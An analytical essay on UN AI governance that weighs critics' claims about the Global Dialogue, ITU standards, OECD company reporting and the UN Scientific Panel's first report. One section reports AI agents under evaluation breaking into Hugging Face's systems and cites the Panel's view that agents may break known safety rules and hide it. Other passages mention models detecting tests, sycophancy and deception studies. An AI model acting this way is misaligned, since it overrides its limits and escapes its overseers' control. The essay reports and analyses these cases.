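The Commission's membership may matter less than the critics suppose, because the Commission can't make rules. It meets once a year and issues calls to action. Stokel-Walker doubts that these will achieve much, since the ITU modelled the Commission on a broadband commission founded in 2010 and a quarter of humanity is still offline. That comparison doesn't prove much, because far more people were offline in 2010 and nobody knows how many the broadband commission helped to connect. The executives are more likely to benefit from regular access to presidents and ministers,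 which civil society groups would also like.

### How a voluntary standard can acquire force

Stokel-Walker's more original reporting came from the ITU's standards workshops, one floor below the main stage. ITU standards are voluntary but can become hard to ignore. If a health ministry wants to buy an AI system and has nobody who can test one, the easiest course is to require a pass on an existing international test. Suppliers who want the contract then design their products for that test, and once enough have done so, other buyers and lenders may start to require it too. Legislators can go further and accept compliance as evidence that a product meets the law. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure because they generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards.

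Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, told Stokel-Walker that international standards bring credibility and access to markets and make a company "more bankable". He has an interest in promoting standards, but they are known to work this way in other industries. Standards also give influence to whoever writes the tests. For example, a heavily censored model could pass a benchmark that measures accuracy but not political censorship.

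Chinese institutions are prominent in this work. A state-backed Chinese academy leads an effort to build a shared testing system, which follows the ITU's 2025 standard for benchmarking large general-purpose models. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on embodied AI, such as robots. Stokel-Walker concludes that China, unlike other countries, has recognised that standards bodies make the real rules when treaties are impossible.

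That goes too far. European bodies are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act and approved the first of them in summer 2026. According to CSIS, the United States hopes to set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American technology. CSIS also judged that China's heavy investment in standards bodies had brought mixed results. Western companies still hold important posts at the ITU. Arnaud Taddei of the American chipmaker Broadcom, who complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, chairs its study group on cybersecurity.

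### Did the Dialogue share power?

In *The Internet Had a North Star*, published a week after the Dialogue, Komaitis (2026) called the event a milestone but not a breakthrough. In his view, the UN had confused consultation with collaboration, since governments made the decisions while companies, open-source developers and civil society were guests.

The organisers spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, add that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. It is unclear whether these suggestions changed anything. Governments were the only group to rank training and other capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. On the agenda, AI's opportunities and the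 gap between rich and poor countries came before safety and human rights. The agenda's order is slight evidence, but it is consistent with Komaitis's view of who was in charge.

He had been more generous a few days earlier. The open letter to the ITU, which he signed, thanks the Dialogue's co-chairs for their efforts to "meaningfully include" civil society and academia. The letter was making a request, which may explain its politeness, and one can praise a consultation while wanting a share in the decisions. Still, the two texts give rather different impressions of the same meeting. The people he quotes in support work for the Global Network Initiative and the human rights group WITNESS, which also signed the letter, so they aren't independent sources. The network also published Aneja and Gupta's assessment.

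Komaitis's larger argument is that the internet had a "North Star" that AI lacks. He writes that governments quarrelled over censorship and surveillance, but that everyone accepted that networks must be able to connect with one another. He is right, but interoperability was a technical aim that people could share without agreeing on what the internet was for. Komaitis thinks AI governance must first settle whether AI is mainly a source of growth, a scientific tool or a weapon, though internet governance never had to settle the equivalent question. The internet's shared aim also did not prevent mass surveillance or the rise of a few dominant companies, which are among the problems he accuses the Dialogue of neglecting.

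A better reason for pessimism is that the incentives differ. A network becomes more useful to its owner when it joins others, so owners largely chose interoperability without being forced. But a government or company that holds back a risky AI system may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Compatibility between different countries' rules could still be a common aim, and is perhaps more achievable because it is modest. Komaitis himself had called it one of the Dialogue's most important ambitions two weeks earlier, and Guterres had listed it among the goals at the launch.

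Komaitis also treats the United States and China as similarly reluctant to build common institutions. This is true of the United States, which sent no senior figure to Geneva to make commitments. A White House adviser did speak there, so Aneja and Gupta's reference to the "absence of the United States" is too strong. But China has consistently backed UN-based governance and is also building its own institution. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that same month. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought this was more show than commitment. They may be right, but China's position still differs from the American one.

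Guterres said the meeting gave every country a seat at the table for the first time. He also called on companies to test their systems for child safety and disclose the systems' full carbon, water and land footprint, though companies are free to refuse both requests. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits, but they accept that the UN lacks the authority to impose them. They also criticize the UN for assuming that wider access to AI is good, whereas Komaitis thought developing countries' demands for access got too little attention on the main stage.

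### The OECD's principles and company reports

Tech Policy Press appears to have published no article devoted to the OECD's AI principles or to its reporting framework for companies. The principles, which the United States endorsed in 2019 during Donald Trump's first term, are that AI should respect human rights and be transparent, safe and accountable. Under the reporting framework, which grew out of a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023, the OECD asks companies to publish accounts of how they manage risks and to update them annually. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* records that 19 companies' reports appeared in April 2025. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version meant to draw in smaller firms (OECD, 2026).

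This gap in the coverage is odd, because a regular cycle of public reports is close to what Bąk and colleagues wanted from the UN. The critics who write for the outlet would also find much to object to in the scheme. Leading AI companies helped design it, participation is voluntary, and the OECD stresses that listing a company is not an endorsement, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Even the G7 seems to have lost some interest, since its leaders' texts in June 2026 did not mention the process.

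## Do its authors' criticisms of the UN Scientific Panel hold up?

The criticisms hold up only in part. The critics are right that the UN has not shown how it handles the interests of the Panel's members and donors, and that the Panel sometimes writes about AI as if nobody had built it. They are less reliable on the contents of the Panel's first report, which includes several things they accuse it of leaving out.

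### The Panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the rules for the UN Scientific Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research on non-military AI and may not prescribe policy.

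More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, according to its *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. An American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit, and Ressa is a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

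The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report mainly warns that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. By one estimate, the length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Governments face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have good evidence of a harm, it may be too late to prevent it. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025.

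The Panel is more hopeful about AI systems built for one task. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because clinics were already there to treat the patients it found. General-purpose models, by contrast, work badly in most languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

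The members wrote the report in about three months, mostly in online meetings, and it shows signs of haste. The summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the body of the report the figure covers only the United States and starts from 1940. The members also describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning unanimous. Outside reviewers would probably have caught these small errors, but the Panel planned its wider consultation with outside experts for after publication.

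### Is the Panel independent?

Tucker and colleagues, of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that outsiders can't tell whether the Panel is independent of states and companies, but they do not accuse it of serving anyone. One of them, Virginia Dignum, discloses that she sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel in the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*, so she is hardly hostile to the idea. But her group had wanted a somewhat different design, with a scientific advisory board to oversee the Panel and review its work (AI Policy Lab, 2025). The General Assembly's resolution does not provide for one.

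Their doubts about the Panel's independence from states are the weaker half of the argument. They compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line, and find it unclear whether the AI Panel faces anything similar. The founding resolution gives governments no such role, and according to the FAQ the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance, but richer countries refused. On paper, then, the Panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC. Governments keep one crude form of influence, since the General Assembly can decide at a review due in 2027 whether the Panel continues.

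The UN's own officials are a greater concern. Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, yet that office now coordinates it. The drafting staff answer to the Panel on content, which offers some protection. Still, the Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers and governments, and writes that an AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. Both may be good ideas, but a panel housed elsewhere might not have picked them out.

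Tucker and colleagues are right about money. The Panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without amounts or conditions. The General Assembly had asked for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a bare list of names barely meets that. The omission matters more because Omidyar Network may have a stake in the subject. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest*, from a conservative outlet, reports that the network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in 2024. In September 2026 Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after his outlet looked into the Panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. That doesn't show that a donor changed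 a word of the report. (Tucker and colleagues also name their own lab's funders without giving amounts, though an opinion piece needs less scrutiny than evidence meant for every government.)

The public can't see the members' interests either. Candidates had to disclose any conflicts when nominated, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the forms. Tucker and colleagues explain that practice varies elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. So the Panel is no more secretive than the IPCC, but it seems to lack a similar committee to review the forms.

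The UN Scientific Panel could use protection from conflicts of interest. The official list, *Panel Members*, includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own models. Another member chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's government, which is one of the donors. The European Union (2025) wants the experts on its own AI panel to be independent of every AI provider, a rule that would probably have excluded several of these people.

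There is a decent case for including company employees, because much of the knowledge about frontier models is held within companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which each working group could have up to three experts with industry ties. Company employees are too small a minority on the Panel to outvote the other members. But readers don't know who drafted the passages about these members' employers.

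### Disagreement and evidence

The Panel's job includes recording scientific disagreement, and Tucker and colleagues complain that it smoothed disagreement over. They slightly misquote the Panel, which wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", not that no member does. The Panel also reports some disputes among researchers quite well, for example by citing both a study that found falling employment among young American workers and Danish data that show almost no effect. But it doesn't indicate where its 40 members themselves disagreed, or how confident they are in each finding. The IPCC attaches standard terms for confidence and likelihood to its main findings, and the Panel could do the same.

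Tucker and colleagues are partly right that the Panel relies on the developers' own evidence. Their example is the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete, but that estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The Panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model would have been a better example, because it draws heavily on the company's own publications.

They also overlook how often the Panel cites Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including for the evidence dilemma. That report is a respectable source, with more than 100 expert contributors. But it is also a co-chair's earlier work, and it supplied one of the Panel's main ideas. If the Panel published a method for choosing evidence, readers could better judge whether relying on the report was reasonable.

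Two of their other complaints are inconsistent with the Panel's text. They write that catastrophic risk crowds out everyday harms, but the Panel gives long sections to discrimination, children's safety, jobs and neglected languages. They also accuse the Panel of treating existing regulation as unfit for frontier models. The Panel does call current rules fragmented and poorly tested, but it adds that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them.

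Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies, three of which the Panel could adopt by itself. It could publish its method for weighing evidence and settling disputes, release records of its deliberations, and report disagreements with the strength of the evidence on each side. The other two depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. One is a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with published declarations, full details of donations and rules on when a member must step aside. The other is pooled funding, so that no donor funds a particular piece of work, with a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

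The best objection to the proposals as a whole is that they would take time. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, according to Oweke, while the Panel has to report every year on a technology that changes monthly. But the Panel and the UN could easily publish declarations and donation amounts before the next annual report in May 2027.

### Does the Panel's definition leave people out?

Salvaggio (2026), a researcher at the University of Cambridge and former fellow of Tech Policy Press, focuses more on the Panel's language in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He compares four texts and argues that official definitions of AI have gradually stopped mentioning the people who make it, so officials who borrow them will ask what AI does but forget to ask what companies chose to build.

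| Text | Where the objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | a system "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | no mention of objectives | systems have "varying degrees of autonomy" |

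The quotations are accurate, and the change is real but not a steady decline. The largest step came in 2023, when the OECD dropped "human-defined". A year later, the EU put "designed" back. The OECD probably made its change for a technical reason. A system that learns from examples can end up pursuing an objective that nobody wrote down, and "implicit objectives" covers that case.

A definition of AI seems unlikely to remove anyone's legal responsibility. The EU AI Act is binding law and does not contain the words "human-defined", yet it places duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems. It defines those companies in separate clauses from AI systems. The OECD's 2019 definition did mention humans, but it was not legally binding, and neither is the Panel's.

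There is even a case for the newer wording, although neither Salvaggio nor the Panel makes it. If a law covered only systems with "human-defined" objectives, a company whose model had picked up a harmful goal in training could argue that the law did not apply because no human had defined that goal. The newer wording prevents this argument by omitting "human-defined".

Salvaggio has better evidence in the Panel's ordinary prose. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, in order to prolong conversations. This wording makes sycophancy sound like the chatbots' plan, when companies trained them on human ratings and then released them. He is also right that the Panel barely mentions the people who label training data.

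But he goes too far in calling the people responsible for the harms "effectively absent". The Panel describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", writes that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and wants laws that give companies a reason to build safer systems. He also accuses the Panel of relying on benchmarks without admitting their limits. In the same chapter, the Panel explains that models may have memorised the answers, that many tests have become too easy, and that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

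### Lying machines and free advertising

Salvaggio's most doubtful factual claim is that models did not learn to lie. He writes that developers prompted them with language that allowed lying as one way to reach an objective. This was a fair warning about some early experiments, in which researchers found deception after creating a situation that invited it.

This criticism doesn't fit what happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the methods developers now use to train agents can leave them with goals that nobody gave them, and such agents may break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done. The Panel isn't neutral about criticism of itself, but if an agent breaks its instructions, the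 wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Salvaggio's conclusion about responsibility holds up better than his account of the cause. The Panel blames training methods, which people choose, and the first lesson it draws from the break-in is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Salvaggio treats "engineered" and "emergent" behaviour as alternatives, but a company can be responsible for a model that deceives people even though no one asked it to, just as a boiler maker is responsible for an explosion that nobody designed.

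He also writes that warnings of existential risk "function as free advertising" for the AI industry. This criticism has some merit. In its pages on Mythos, the Panel repeats Anthropic's account of how the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which is good publicity for the company. The Panel also estimates that leading AI companies' combined annual revenue has grown from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion, so the warnings have not visibly put customers off.

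Other evidence from 2026 suggests that warnings about AI don't always help the companies that build it. The US government issued the June export-control directive because it feared what Anthropic's models could do, and the directive cost the company sales of its best products for 18 days. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the Panel pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny as practices that AI could borrow from aviation and medicine, and few companies would want that kind of publicity. Even when a warning is good for business, it can still be true.

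### Does wider access deepen dependence?

McNeil, a doctoral student at McMaster University in Canada, largely accepts the Panel's account of who controls AI. But he objects that the UN warns about a few companies' power while encouraging poorer countries to adopt AI, which usually means buying chips, cloud services and models from those companies.

The Panel clearly gives the warning. It describes steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market, as Nvidia does in AI chip design, and it writes that countries relying on foreign models may lose control over safeguards and standards. McNeil is less accurate about the encouragement, because the Panel does not call for rapid adoption. It lists "rapid, unchecked deployment" among the dangers and repeats that access alone brings little benefit. But it also suggests that better access to computing power would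 make countries less dependent "while opening new markets for suppliers", which fits McNeil's suspicion rather well.

He presents a Global AI Fund as the Panel's answer to dependence. Guterres backed the fund in Geneva as a way to provide skills, data and computing power. The Panel attributes it to him and writes only that it "may help". The idea is older than the Panel, since Dignum's advisory body proposed both the fund and the Panel in the same report. McNeil worries that large technology companies would contribute cloud time, models and training courses instead of money, and that recipients would then be tied to their products. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, is more critical, arguing that the more important divide is between the owners of AI and everyone else, and that the fund would only conceal that divide.

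Whether access increases dependence depends largely on what a country gets access to. If a ministry uses a model through a foreign company's cloud, the company or its government can suddenly cut it off. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't take the model back. The Panel itself makes this point, and adds that users can remove such a model's safeguards. The ministry would still need chips, probably Nvidia's, but chips it already owns keep working after a dispute with the supplier.

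McNeil's argument is stronger on concentration than on dependence. A country can gain more control over its own systems while its purchases make Nvidia richer, and he is right that spreading AI and breaking up market power are different aims. He also criticises the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control, but governments forbade the Panel to prescribe policy. Even so, it commented favourably on the Secretary-General's fund, while mentioning competition law only in a list of questions for further study.

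The UN's defenders could also ask what would happen without a fund, though none seems to have. More than a billion people already use conversational AI every week, mostly through products from a few companies, and citizens will use these products even if their governments stay out of the market. Governments that bought together might at least get better terms. The fund's rules would then matter more than whether it exists. If it took donations mainly as cloud credits, McNeil's prediction would probably come true, but cash spent on local engineers, shared hardware and open-weight models would leave the recipients with something they could keep.
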